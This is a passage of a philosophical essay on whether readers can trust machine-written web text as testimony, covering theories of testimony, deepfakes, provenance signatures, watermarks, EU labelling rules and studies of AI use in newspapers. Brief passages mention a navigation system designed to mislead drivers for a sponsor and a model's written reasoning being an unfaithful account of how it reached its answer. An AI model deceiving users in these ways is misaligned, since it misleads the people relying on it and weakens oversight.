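These examples come from 2023, and chatbots can now search the web and link to the pages they use. This solves much of the problem for a lawyer who opens the link and reads the decision, but it does not help the reader of an unsigned page that cites nothing. Magnus also doubts that a single accuracy figure would help users much, because accuracy varies with the system, the version, the topic and the wording of the question. A reductionist could ask for narrower figures, such as a particular version's accuracy on drug doses, although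 those figures would become less informative with each update to the chatbot.

Adapting a rule from the sociologist Harry Collins, Magnus advises against trusting a chatbot without a reason that one could explain clearly. This requirement is close to what a reductionist asks for, and it still allows trust when there is such a reason. Magnus notes that Wikipedia became easier to trust partly because it changed its policies to make misinformation harder to introduce.

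### Children who trust before they have evidence

Small children seem to learn from testimony long before they can assess speakers. Graham (2018) argues in *Formulating reductionism about testimonial warrant and the challenge from childhood testimony* that reductionism has three requirements that small children do not meet. The hearer must have reasons that do not come from testimony, those reasons must be justified independently of testimony, and the hearer must use them. A toddler whose father says there is milk in the fridge appears to learn this without meeting any of these requirements.

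Croce (2022), in *On testimonial knowledge and its functions*, describes several replies. Some reductionists deny that toddlers gain knowledge in this way, some treat childhood as an exception, and some cite experiments in which young children distinguish accurate speakers from inaccurate ones. Lackey (2005), in *Testimony and the Infant/Child Objection*, argues that if the objection defeats reductionism, a similar one defeats anti-reductionism, the view that a hearer may believe what she is told if she has no undefeated reason for doubt. A child too young to have reasons for trust may also be too young to appreciate reasons for doubt. Graham thinks neither Lackey's argument nor the experiments save reductionism.

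Tomoji Shogenji gives a more ambitious reply in *A Defense of Reductionism about Testimonial Justification of Beliefs*. A child learns the word "bitter" partly by hearing people use it when they taste things she also finds bitter. Each such occasion supports both a belief about what the word means and a belief that people use it truthfully. By the time she can understand testimony, her own experience could already justify trusting it, even though she would never reason like this herself.

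Shogenji's reply works best for the people at the child's table, who talk about things she can taste and see. It applies much less to a machine's statement on a subject she cannot observe. The objection, if it succeeds, shows only that toddlers may trust without evidence. The traveller and the carer are adults who can ask where a page came from.

### When the references are testimony too

Adults have a different problem, which is that their evidence for trusting testimony often depends on other testimony. A traveller asked why he trusts a timetable site, for example, will probably mention its reviews, its search ranking or a friend's recommendation. Coady argues that reductionists reason in a circle if their evidence for the reliability of testimony includes testimony, and that they have far too little evidence if they use only what they have checked in person.

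Fricker avoids the dilemma by refusing to justify all testimony at once. Hearers may use what they have already learned from others, as long as they do not simply assume that the present speaker is trustworthy. Shogenji takes on the larger task. Let C be the hypothesis that testimony is generally credible, T the fact that people have made certain reports, and O something the hearer observes for herself. Then, by the rules of probability:

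If P(O | C and T) > P(O | T), then P(C | O and T) > P(C | T).

If an observation is more likely when testimony is credible, then making that observation is evidence that testimony is credible. This isn't circular, because T includes only the fact that people made the reports, not that the reports are true. Suppose some people report snow in Maine, and others have said that southbound trains usually come from there. If testimony is credible, the next southbound train will probably have snow on its roof. Seeing that snow supports the hypothesis without a trip to Maine. Such small confirmations happen all day long, and Shogenji thinks that together they are enough.

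An invented example shows how machine-written references could make this circularity worse. A traveller thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a timetable site is reliable. Tonight's ferry has a 95 per cent chance of leaving at the stated time if the site is reliable, and a 20 per cent chance if it isn't. If he watches the ferry leave on time, the probability that the site is reliable rises to about 83 per cent. Suppose he stays at home and reads glowing reviews of the site instead. If a model produces such reviews for reliable and unreliable sites alike, he is equally likely to see them either way, so the probability stays at 50 per cent however many he reads.

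The traveller can check directly by going to the harbour. The carer can't check as reliably by watching the patient, who may recover despite the wrong dose or get worse despite the right one. She needs a source whose credentials do not depend on more web pages, such as the pharmacist.

Another difficulty is that Shogenji's hypothesis concerns testimony in general. On a web with many kinds of author, accurate reports by people could keep confirming it while nobody tested the reports by machines. Fricker calls testimony a "rag-bag category" in how likely its statements are to be true, and she would look for separate generalisations about particular subjects and types of speaker. That seems the better approach here, although it only works if readers know which type of speaker they are dealing with.

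Croce suggests that reductionists could let the community do most of the checking. A client may believe her accountant because other clients and accountants have dealt with him and found him honest and knowledgeable. She only needs evidence that members usually follow the community's rules and lose credibility or membership if they don't. But nobody can expel the author of an unsigned page, and the community's checks are less reliable if the people doing them depend on machine-written references themselves.

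### What a monitored default would do differently

Goldberg and Henderson's monitored default comes close to Fricker's position. Fricker says that a duty to watch constantly for signs of trouble is not very different from a duty to assess the speaker. Croce argues that reductionists and anti-reductionists can also agree about most familiar cases. Both can say, for example, that a detective should not simply believe a witness. A reductionist will say this is because the detective needs evidence of the witness's reliability, and an anti-reductionist will say it is because the witness's stress or motive to lie is a defeater. Croce ends by asking whether everyday examples can settle the dispute.

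Unsigned pages are a better test, because they often give no sign either way. Suppose a drug page is up to date, contradicts nothing else the carer has read and recommends a dose that sounds reasonable. A simple monitored default allows her to believe it, unless knowing that machines write many pages is itself a defeater. Fricker's view does not allow this, because doses are not among the things that people nearly always get right, and the carer knows nothing about the author's competence. Fricker adds that people are more inclined to check a speaker's credentials when a lot depends on the answer.

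The ferry page is a less clear case. Fricker might let the traveller believe a harbour clerk about the time of the last sailing, since he can see that the clerk works there. The page gives him no such information, and Fricker's defaults rest on facts about people. If machines write most pages, he needs some reason to think pages like this one are usually right. Under a monitored default, however, he can keep believing them until something looks wrong.

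The two approaches require effort at different times. A reader who asks for evidence first has to investigate a new site before relying on it, but once he knows its times are accurate, he can read it as casually as anyone else. A reader who trusts by default can use the site immediately. If it is accurate, he has avoided an unnecessary investigation. If its times are wrong but look normal, his monitoring will not catch the error, and he may find out only when he misses his boat.

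## The view that machine output is not testimony

Reductionists and anti-reductionists disagree about what entitles a hearer to believe testimony, but both can accept that a web page stating a sailing time is testimony. Other philosophers hold that only someone who can be held responsible for a statement can testify. If they are right, neither Reid's trust nor Fricker's assessment of the speaker's sincerity applies to a page that a language model wrote. On this view, the traveller should treat the sailing time like a thermometer reading and believe it only if he has evidence that the model is reliable.

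### Giving one's word

Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, distinguishes telling someone something from merely asserting it in their presence. Suppose a man seems to need the time, and a woman tells him it is noon. If he thinks her word gives him no reason at all to believe it, he slights her. If he only overhears her telling someone else, he can ignore what she says without slighting her, because she wasn't addressing him. He can also doubt what she tells him without slighting her if he has seen her bang her watch against a lamp-post, because he mistrusts the watch and not her.

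Hinchman explains these differences by treating telling as an invitation to trust. A speaker sincerely tells a hearer something when she asserts it, intending him to gain a reason to believe it by recognising that intention, and he does recognise it. This reason can be defeated, but it does not come from evidence that she is reliable. By offering it, she takes on part of the responsibility for his belief. If someone later challenges him, he may ask her for her grounds, and if she has none, he can complain that she misled him.

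Moran (2005) also argues, in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, that a statement becomes a reason to believe because the speaker openly assumes responsibility for its truth. This reason differs in kind from ordinary evidence. A wet umbrella is evidence of rain whatever its owner intends, but a speaker who says "It's raining" gives us a reason to believe it by giving her word. Philosophers call this the assurance view.

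It is a form of anti-reductionism, but it offers a reader of machine-written text much less than Burge's theory does. A language model cannot owe anyone an explanation or take the blame if someone relies on what it says and misses a boat. If testimony gives its special kind of reason for belief only when a speaker accepts these responsibilities, the model's sentences do not give that kind of reason.

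The assurance view is weakest where it claims that an assurance isn't evidence. A known liar can accept responsibility as solemnly as anyone, but hearers still have little reason to believe him. Some philosophers therefore say that speakers risk their reputations on what they tell people, and that hearers can treat this risk as evidence that the speaker has been careful. On this version, a machine lacks one kind of evidence that human speakers usually supply, but a good test record could make up for it. This fits the carer's situation better, because she needs the right dose from the drug page, and a relationship with its author matters only if it makes the dose more likely to be right.

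### Instruments and speakers

Sanford Goldberg distinguishes beliefs based on an instrument's output from beliefs based on another speaker's testimony. Freiman (2023) sets out this distinction in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, along with several accounts of how instruments give knowledge. Ernest Sosa holds that people may trust their senses by default, because evolution gave them senses that already work, but that they need some rational basis for trusting an instrument. They get it mainly by using the instrument and finding it accurate. Alan Millar explains how instruments give knowledge with the example of a fuel gauge, whose needle points to half because the tank is half full.

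A ferry page can resemble a fuel gauge if a program fills in the time from the harbour's database. A general language model is harder to treat as an instrument because it doesn't measure any one thing in the world. Freiman objects more broadly that theories of instruments deal with signs such as needles and green lights, whereas a chatbot's user has to assess a claim in ordinary language.

Relying on an instrument also means relying on people. Goldberg (2017), in *Epistemically engineered environments*, argues that users are entitled to expect certain things of an instrument's designers and manufacturers, and sometimes of whoever maintains it. He applies this to Bertrand Russell's case of a person who looks at a stopped clock and happens to get the right time. Most philosophers say the belief is justified but isn't knowledge. Goldberg replies that if there is a practice of keeping public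 clocks wound, the failure to wind this one may also defeat the justification. Readers of a harbour's official timetable page are probably also entitled to expect someone to update it. It is hard to see what readers of an unsigned page could expect of its maker, or from whom they could expect it.

Freiman rejects the suggestion that the people who wrote the model's training text are the real testifiers, because they never intended to tell anyone what the model now says. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) describes a text-trained model as inheriting "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing". It also predicts that training will preserve the general patterns of a practice more consistently than the identity of sources or the reasons for doubting them. For example, a model might reproduce the style of a dosage leaflet but lose the notice that withdrew the leaflet.

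Someone who denies that machine output is testimony can still believe it. Elizabeth Fricker calls automated train announcements "fake testimony", but she thinks a passenger who discovers that a machine is speaking can go on believing the announcement. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) concludes that present language models cannot make assertions but can transmit knowledge in another way. In practice, the view means only that belief in a machine's output needs support from something other than the machine's word.

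### Proposals for machine speakers

Some philosophers would rather widen the idea of a speaker than class chatbots with fuel gauges. Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, wrote before the present language models, about systems such as those that compose driving directions. He proposed that something is a "speech actant", an original source of messages, to the extent that it meets five conditions:

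1. The content and force of a message come from the system's own inferences and use of language.
2. The system actively delivers the message.
3. It is usually sensitive to what would make the message appropriate, such as relevance.
4. When it presents something as true, it usually responds to the evidence, to its other commitments and to the truth.
5. The message could be insincere, in the sense that it departs by design from the norms of assertion.

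A thermometer does not qualify because it makes no inference of its own. A route planner does better, since it can almost instantly produce directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk that engineers at Google may never have considered. A machine can meet the insincerity condition if the deceit is built into its design. Nickel imagines a coffee chain that pays a navigation company to send drivers past its shops while the device presents the route as the fastest. A language model meets the first condition far more fully than the systems Nickel had in mind, but whether it meets the fourth depends on the subject and on what information it has.

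In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", for some machine output. He accepts that machines have no intentions, and that blame and trust belong with the people and institutions behind them. An output counts as AI-testimony if it states or implies a proposition, if an AI generated it and an algorithm delivered it with no other human directly involved, and if receiving it feels to the hearer much like receiving testimony from a person. If a phone reads aloud a text message from Freiman's brother, the message is still the brother's testimony. But a virtual assistant gives AI-testimony when it uses a public database to report how many vaccine doses have been given so far, because nobody thought of that particular sentence.

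Under Freiman's full definition, a person gets knowledge by AI-testimony if these conditions hold and the proposition is true. Taken literally, this is too broad. A model's lucky guess about a sailing time would give the traveller knowledge, although the same guess from a stranger would not. The definition needs a further condition linking the output to the facts. That condition would have to specify when a reader may believe the machine, which is the question the new category was supposed to help answer.

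Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, goes further than Freiman, defending technological testimony and arguing that no intermediate category is needed between human speech and instrument readings. Weng Hong also looks for norms to deal with the problems that accepting such testimony may cause. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, complains that revising concepts does little to answer the important questions about relying on AI. He would keep the concept of testimony as it is and model AI systems as human testifiers where the two are similar in the respects that matter. This seems sensible, but it depends entirely on choosing the right respects. For example, a carer who models the author of the drug page as a pharmacist has assumed the competence she needed to establish.

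### Chatbots as informants on most subjects

People's habits don't fit neatly with any of these proposals. Miranda Fricker (not Elizabeth Fricker, the critic of gullibility) distinguishes an informant, who conveys information as a participant in a conversation, from a mere source of information, such as a thermometer. We check whether a thermometer is accurate but do not wonder whether it is honest. Petruzella's observations of how people challenge and cite chatbots suggest that people treat chatbots as informants, with one large exception. People assess a chatbot's claim that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066, but when a chatbot says that it finds a problem interesting, they tend to dismiss the remark without considering it.

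People who believe a chatbot about Hastings but not about its own feelings usually argue that it learned to talk about feelings from human writing. Petruzella points out that it also learned about Hastings from human writing, so this cannot by itself justify the difference. It is also inconsistent to accept a chatbot's denial that it has feelings but explain away an affirmation as a product of training, as people often do. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, found that the standard denial was almost absent from the enormous body of text that models learn from first, but common in the small, selected set of example dialogues used to train them later. This is a good reason not to take the denials at face value either.

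Petruzella considers a more serious defence of the exception. Historians examined evidence about Hastings, and their findings entered the training text. No similar route connects a model's inner states, if it has any, to its statements about them, because the text describes human feelings. Petruzella replies that people's reports of their own feelings don't come through an external route like this either, and that we trust chatbots about facts mainly because we can check what they say.

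The second reply concedes a lot. If a chatbot has been right about hundreds of dates that people checked, they have some reason to believe it about the next one. But they have no checked reports of its feelings to give them a similar reason to believe it about those. Likewise, a thermometer that measures temperature well may be useless for humidity. So someone who treats all of a chatbot's statements as instrument readings can consistently trust it about dates and not about its feelings, provided he also gives no weight to its denials that it has feelings. Petruzella's complaint applies to people who treat the chatbot as a speaker but dismiss what it says about its feelings. It is uncertain how many people do this, because Petruzella relies on introspection, product design and everyday behaviour rather than a survey.

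### When nobody knows who wrote the page

The rule that people's word deserves trust and machine output needs evidence is easy to follow when the reader knows the source, as with a pharmacist behind a counter or a chatbot in a labelled window. He can't apply it to the unsigned ferry page, because he doesn't know whether a harbour clerk or a model wrote it.

On Hinchman's analysis, this ignorance matters even if the clerk did write the page. Telling succeeds when the hearer recognises the speaker's intention to give him a reason. This can happen in writing, since Hinchman allows that an author can tell something to the readers of a journal. But a traveller who seriously doubts that anyone is addressing him can't recognise such an intention. He could estimate a 60 per cent chance that a person wrote the page, and judge that such a person would probably be right, but he would then be weighing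 evidence rather than taking anyone's word.

Mixed authorship makes it even harder to decide whether a page is testimony. A clerk might type in the sailing times and have a model turn them into sentences, or the model might write the entire page and the clerk might then read it and correct one figure. If the clerk writes in Norwegian and a program translates the page, Nickel would still count the clerk as the author, because he regards translation software as a medium. The edited page is harder to classify, and Freiman's requirement that no other human be directly involved leaves open how much editing counts as involvement. Different sentences on one page may also have different origins. The clerk may have supplied tonight's departure time while the model added, without a source, that the ferry also runs on public holidays.

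The traveller could adopt one rule for all unsigned pages. If he treats them all as machine output, he will ask for evidence even when a page's human author knew the subject well. If he treats them all as testimony, he will give models the trust that, on the assurance view, only people should get. Asking for evidence is safer when the page gives a drug dose, but neither rule makes the distinction between people and machines that the assurance view depends on.

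### Who vouches for published machine text

The view is more useful when somebody publishes the text under their own name. Nickel thinks it absurd to hold a computer accountable for an assertion, but he says a machine can be a proxy speaker. He compares it to an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to buy flour. She chooses the bag and talks to the shopkeeper, but any question about why the family bought that flour goes to her father. In the same way, law or convention can assign responsibility for a machine's words to the person or company that uses it.

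Companies have a motive to avoid responsibility for what their automated systems say. In Nickel's example, an automated system sells airline tickets without accounting for a recent price rise, and the airline claims that the sales don't bind it because they didn't reflect its intentions. If the airline succeeds, nobody is responsible for what the system said. Nickel expects hearers to take artificial speech more or less seriously depending on how courts and institutions settle such cases.

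But a publisher can accept responsibility for a claim without having grounds for it. On Hinchman's account, a teller should be able to produce a reason when challenged. A ferry company that publishes a machine-written timetable can point to its own schedule, so the traveller may take the page as the company's word. A business that generates ten thousand medical pages and reads none of them might be willing to pay damages, but if the carer asks why the dose is right, it can only answer that the model wrote it. The business's name on the page therefore gives her very little reason to believe the dose is right.

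Publishers can also decline to give their word. Hinchman observes that speakers sometimes phrase things indirectly so that a hearer cannot later hold them accountable. A publisher does much the same when it adds a line at the foot of the drug page warning that the text may contain errors and that readers should consult a doctor. It would be odd for the carer to claim that the publisher had given its word for the dose when it had expressly declined to.

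She is in a better position if a pharmacist has reviewed and signed the page, because then a competent person has looked at the dose and agreed to answer for it. But a model can generate a pharmacist's name as easily as a dose, so the signature helps her only if she can find the pharmacist and ask.

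## The view that trust should attach to sources rather than statements

On this view, people should decide which sources to trust rather than assess each statement separately, because what they learn about a source bears on its other statements. A carer who traces a drug page to a real pharmacist, for example, learns something about every other page that pharmacist signs. Believing everything exposes people to whatever anyone publishes, and checking every claim takes more time than anyone has. Checking fifty factual claims a day at five minutes each would take more than four hours. But an hour spent finding out who runs a timetable site, and how often its times have been right, can help a reader for years.

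Readers who follow this policy look first at the outlet, institution or person behind a statement. A reductionist can adopt the policy because a source's record is evidence about its next statement. An anti-reductionist can adopt it too, and might believe identifiable sources by default and treat the lack of one as a reason for doubt. The ferry traveller would believe the harbour's site, whether a clerk or a model wrote it, and ignore the unsigned page.

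Trusting sources rather than statements works only if readers can tell that a statement comes from the source it names. The source must also have a relevant track record and something to lose by being wrong. Signatures and similar tools help readers identify sources, but do much less to make sources reliable.

### Recordings as a backstop

Named speakers have a reputation to lose. Rini (2020) argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* that audio and video recordings give them a further reason to be truthful. She calls recordings an epistemic backstop, meaning a check that helps keep testimony honest.

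Sometimes a recording corrects testimony directly. In 1974 Richard Nixon and his aides denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up. Then he handed over a June 1972 tape of him ordering the CIA to interfere in the FBI's inquiry, and within weeks he resigned. Rini thinks the possibility of a recording matters even more. Anyone who describes a public event knows that somebody may have filmed it, so even a dishonest witness has a reason to be accurate. She suspects that false testimony has declined significantly since recording became widespread, but she offers no measurement and allows that the effect may be limited to public events.

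Recordings can serve as an independent check on testimony because viewers don't have to take anyone's word for what they show. Rini once saw a painting of a temple at Agrigento in Sicily, which she had visited, and felt that something was wrong with it. A photograph showed that the painting's angle was impossible, and the painter had chosen it to improve the composition. A painting is only as reliable as its painter, while a photograph normally gives viewers something close to direct perception. If anyone can fake a convincing recording, recordings also become only as reliable as the people who supply them. They are then another form of testimony and can't independently check the rest.

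Deepfakes, fake recordings that a machine-learning program makes from real ones, could bring this about. Rini worries less that people will believe deepfakes than that the public will have no way to settle arguments over whether important recordings are real. People would come to doubt genuine recordings too, and anyone caught on tape could call it fake. Witnesses would then have less to fear from lying, even about events that nobody had filmed.

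One objection is that people have altered photographs for more than a century and testimony has survived. Rini replies that people have been able to check photographs against video, and that those who doubt one video can ask for another. In 2016 Donald Trump's campaign denied that its manager had grabbed a reporter and said no camera had captured the incident. Reporters then found two videos of it from different angles. The second video was strong evidence because nobody could have faked it so quickly. If a program can generate a matching second angle overnight, a second video no longer independently confirms the first.

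Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, argues that viewers have always relied on the people who make, edit and publish recordings, and on norms against faking, so recordings never worked like eyesight. American newspapers of the late nineteenth century routinely printed altered pictures, and in 1898 the editor of a photography magazine wrote that everybody faked. Around that time, journalists were building a professional identity based on reporting facts, and "fake" became a term of abuse. News photographers won the public's trust by committing themselves to the truth, even though pictures could still be altered.

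This history is good evidence for trusting sources. A picture agency that dismisses photographers for faking gives people a reason to believe its pictures, even if software could produce the same images. But the norms worked on people whom an editor could dismiss, and they do little to restrain someone who uploads a clip from an anonymous account. Habgood-Coote's argument that convincing deepfakes are hard to make no longer holds, because it relies on the crude deepfakes of 2022 and generators have improved so much since then.

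### Signed provenance records

If viewers can't tell from a recording where it came from, a digital record might show them. C2PA, a technical standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, attaches such a record to a file:

1. A camera, editing program or publisher's system computes a hash of the content, a short code that would come out differently if anyone changed it.
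2. The software puts the hash in a record called a manifest, along with statements about how the file came into being, such as whether an AI system generated it.
3. It signs the manifest with a secret key. A certificate links the signer to a matching public key, which anyone can use to test the signature but not to forge one.
4. The viewer's software computes the hash again, tests the signature and checks that the certificate comes from an issuer on a list of trusted ones.
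5. If someone edits the file in a compatible program, the program adds a new signed manifest that refers to the earlier one.

A valid signature shows that someone with the key signed this content and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't show that the content is true. If the harbour office signs last winter's timetable by mistake, the signature is still valid. A camera can sign a photograph of a screen showing a fake. The statements in the manifest are also testimony, and the signature proves only that the signer made them.

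A missing record shows even less, because many devices don't add one, websites often remove it when they resize a picture, and a person who copies a sentence from a signed page leaves the record behind. Signatures therefore help honest sources prove that something is theirs more than they help readers expose dishonest ones. They would restore part of Rini's backstop, but viewers would have to trust the camera's maker and the certificate's issuer as well as what they see.

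### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself. Google's SynthID, for example, can add one to text as a language model writes it. The model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it usually has several suitable candidates. In a simple watermarking scheme, the software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to mark about half the candidates as "green", a selection that looks random to anyone without the key. It then makes the model more likely to choose the green ones.

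A detector that has the key counts the green tokens. An ordinary passage of 200 tokens contains about 100 of them and hardly ever more than 120. If a passage contains 140, the wording almost certainly came from a model using that key.

The watermark survives copying and pasting but usually not thorough rewriting by a person or another model. People who download a model and run it themselves can also leave the watermark out, so text without one may still be machine-written. The method also requires that the model have a choice of words. If the last ferry leaves at 9.40, the model can't change the time to fit the watermark, and a sentence that short has too few tokens for a reliable test.

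A reader can learn from a positive result whose record to consult, but not whether the text is true. The carer could find out how accurate that model has been on drug doses, though she still wouldn't know whether a pharmacist had checked the page.

### One person, one account

A timetable site's reputation means little if one operator can post a thousand reviews of it under different names. Systems for proof of personhood try to show that each account belongs to a different human being:

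1. An issuer checks that the applicant is a person who has not enrolled before, for example by inspecting a passport or scanning an iris.
2. The issuer gives the person a digital credential, which they keep on their phone.
3. When the person opens an account on a website, the phone proves that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. It does this with a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of showing that a statement is true without disclosing anything else.
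4. The phone also produces a code that is always the same for that person on that website but different on every other. The website can refuse a second account, and two websites cannot use their codes to match up their users.

The proof shows that a distinct person enrolled, but not that this person is honest, knows anything about ferries or wrote the review. People can paste in text from a chatbot, or sell or lend their credentials. A thousand verified reviews are better evidence than a thousand unverified ones because they are harder to fake, but they aren't independent if the reviewers all asked the same chatbot about the site.

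### Labels that the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the audio, images, video and text these systems produce in a form that software can detect, as far as this is technically feasible. It separately requires organisations that use the systems to label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated or AI-manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* describes these labelling duties.

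The transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026 (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). Providers with systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Ropes & Gray, *You Talkin to Me*).

The duty to label text does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Media companies may rely on their existing editorial procedures to meet this exception, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. So a model may have written an entire unlabelled article even if everyone obeys the law. In effect, the law lets a publisher's responsibility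 replace a label, which is what someone who bases trust on the source would want.

A label shows that the publisher admits to using AI, not that the text is false. The publisher of an unsigned web page about a drug can leave the label off, because regulators would have to track him down before fining him.

### Credentials for artificial agents

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (March 2026), Marchal, Chan and colleagues call watermarks and similar tools necessary but insufficient. They point out that people can mislead with a genuine image taken out of context, and that many uses of AI are harmless. They propose turning AI agents themselves into sources that people have good grounds to trust. They use "epistemic AI agent" to mean a system that can pursue goals such as finding things out without continuous human input, and that changes the information other people rely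 on. An agent that gathered news or reorganised an archive by itself would qualify, whether or not it had beliefs.

Before it was widely used, such an agent would have to show its competence in expert-supervised tests, including tests of whether it kept up as facts changed. Its claims would have to be falsifiable. On request, it would list its evidence, explain how it had weighed conflicting reports and state what would make its conclusion wrong. For example, it might tell the traveller that it had used the harbour's winter timetable and that its answer would not hold once the summer service began. It would also have to admit what it didn't know and revise its views, as an intellectually honest person does.

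Each agent would carry a credential identifying its developer or owner, its model version and its main training data. Two agents would log any exchange of information in a standard, unalterable form, and a third agent could examine the logs if the two disagreed. Libraries, universities and cultural organisations would maintain "knowledge sanctuaries", collections of human-vetted material that could be used for reference.

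Unlike an unsigned page, a machine with credentials would have a stable name under which it could build a record. But each update to the machine would make that record less informative, as with any chatbot's accuracy figures. The audit trail is the weakest part of the plan. Marchal and colleagues concede that the reasoning a model writes out is often not a faithful account of how it reached its answer, and that a detailed explanation can make users trust it too much. They set out requirements but do not report a trial of them. They also work for Google, which develops such agents, although they want the public to take part in setting the standards.

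In *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) concentrate on the individual answer. A system can be reliable on average and still give no sign that it has reached the limits of its competence. They argue that users need such signs and a practical way to inspect and challenge the answer. Citations alone aren't enough, because the user must be able to tell whether the cited source supports the claim. This is a difficulty for any policy of trusting sources, because a source's record is an average over many statements and the carer is relying on one statement about a dose.

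### What a newspaper's name guarantees

Newspapers should be a favourable case for trusting sources, because they have names, editors and reputations. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, examined 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram, a program that estimates whether a model wrote a text, labelled 5.2 per cent of the articles AI-generated and 3.9 per cent a mixture of human and machine writing.

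The researchers then read 200 of the flagged articles, each from a different newspaper. Only 7 disclosed any use of AI. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 allowed it and 2 prohibited it.

Detectors make mistakes, and some of the researchers work for the company that makes Pangram. But in their test, it flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion articles from before ChatGPT's release, so false alarms probably explain very little of the 9 per cent. The "mixed" label is harder to interpret because it doesn't show whether a model drafted the article or only polished a few paragraphs.

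Readers could infer something from a newspaper's name. Pangram flagged 1.7 per cent of articles in papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3 per cent in smaller ones. The rate was over 15 per cent at two newspaper groups and under 1 per cent at two others. But it also varied within papers. At the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal* taken together, the detector flagged 4.6 per cent of opinion pieces and 0.7 per cent of other articles, and most of the writers of flagged opinion pieces were occasional contributors. A reader who trusts one of these papers because of its reporters may therefore be reading someone who rarely writes for it.

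Some bylines name people who do not exist. Russell and colleagues found that one outlet, *Argonaut*, consisted entirely of machine-written articles under the names of invented reporters.

Readers would have less reason to care who wrote an article if editors caught the errors. The researchers checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 it had labelled human-written. They found at least one fabricated or false claim, such as an invented quotation or a wrong date, in 41 of the first group and 5 of the second. Newspapers with the fewest editors may also use the most AI, which could explain part of the difference. Still, if these rates held and a newspaper whose staff used to write everything started generating half its articles, the share with such an error would rise from 5 to 23 per cent, and readers who relied on the newspaper's past record would have no warning.

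Those readers need the paper to say when it changes its methods. A law like the EU's might not require American papers to do this, because the editorial exception covers papers that review their articles and take responsibility for them.

### Newcomers, anonymous speakers and privacy

Trusting sources on their record favours those that already have one. If readers ignore a new site because they don't know it, they never find out that its ferry times are accurate. An old newspaper can stay trusted for years after dismissing most of its reporters. Readers who learn that small papers use more AI may also start to doubt the small papers whose staff still write every word. Marchal and colleagues warn that AI agents, like search engines, could make less mainstream knowledge even harder to find.

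Defenders of the policy can reply that sources people already trust can vouch for newcomers. The harbour can link to the new timetable site, and a professional register can confirm that a pharmacist is qualified on her first day at work. The reply is good when the vouching body has no reason to keep newcomers out. It is less convincing if established companies decide which certificate issuers go on the trusted list, because readers' software would then reject a newcomer's signature however accurate the site was.

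Anonymous speakers have a harder time earning trust. A nurse who discovers that her hospital has been giving patients the wrong dose may not dare to sign her name. A blogger can build a reputation without revealing a legal name by signing every post with the same key, but the nurse may speak only once. Her best option is probably a journalist who checks her identity in private and publishes the story under the newspaper's name, though this makes her dependent on an established outlet.

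Some people have good reason not to want that dependence. Karnatak and colleagues note that societies can systematically give some people's word less credit than it deserves. Rini adds that smartphone videos of police brutality against Black people in the United States have helped marginalised groups confront a public that did not believe them. Such videos can persuade people who know nothing about who filmed them. If viewers came to accept only recordings from known outlets, these groups would lose one of their best means of being believed. Phones that signed every video could help, since the signature could show that a camera had made the recording without identifying the camera's owner. But viewers might then treat every unsigned video as a fake, including those from older phones.

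Provenance records also create a risk of surveillance, as Marchal and colleagues acknowledge. A record of when, where and on which device someone filmed a protest would help a court, but also a government that wanted to punish that person. Iris scans carry another risk, because people cannot change their eyes if someone steals the data. Designers can reduce these risks by leaving names and places out of the record and by using zero-knowledge proofs. These measures don't help much if websites still insist on a full identity, or if nobody believes people who refuse to give one.

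The most promising reply is to ask for identification only where an error could do serious harm. The carer has good reason to want a pharmacist's name, but nobody needs the name of a passenger who posts that the evening ferry was late.

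## How much text is machine-written, how often it is false, and whether its errors are shared

How far readers can trust unsigned pages by default depends partly on empirical facts. To judge how likely the ferry page is to be right, a traveller needs to know what share of pages machines write and how often those pages are wrong. A carer who finds the same dose on several pages also needs to know whether machines tend to make the same mistakes.

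### Why the estimates differ

The largest study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), estimates that about 24 per cent of web pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had generated or edited. It sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and counted only those with at least 500 characters, because detectors are unreliable on much shorter text.

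The share varies a good deal across the web. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many other sites link to them, giving more weight to links from sites that are widely linked themselves. Among the most linked sites, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, the share was 11.6 per cent. Among the least linked, which include small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, it was 27.5 per cent. It was also much higher on .com addresses (29.5 per cent) than on .gov and .edu addresses (about 6 per cent each). An unsigned page about an island ferry is probably in the part of the web where the share is highest.

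A second study of the same archive, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), reached a much lower figure. It took 10,000 English pages at random from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. In the July 2026 sample, 10 per cent of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. The gap between the two studies is wider when only English pages are compared, because Visokay and colleagues found a higher share on those pages (32.8 per cent) than on the web as a whole.

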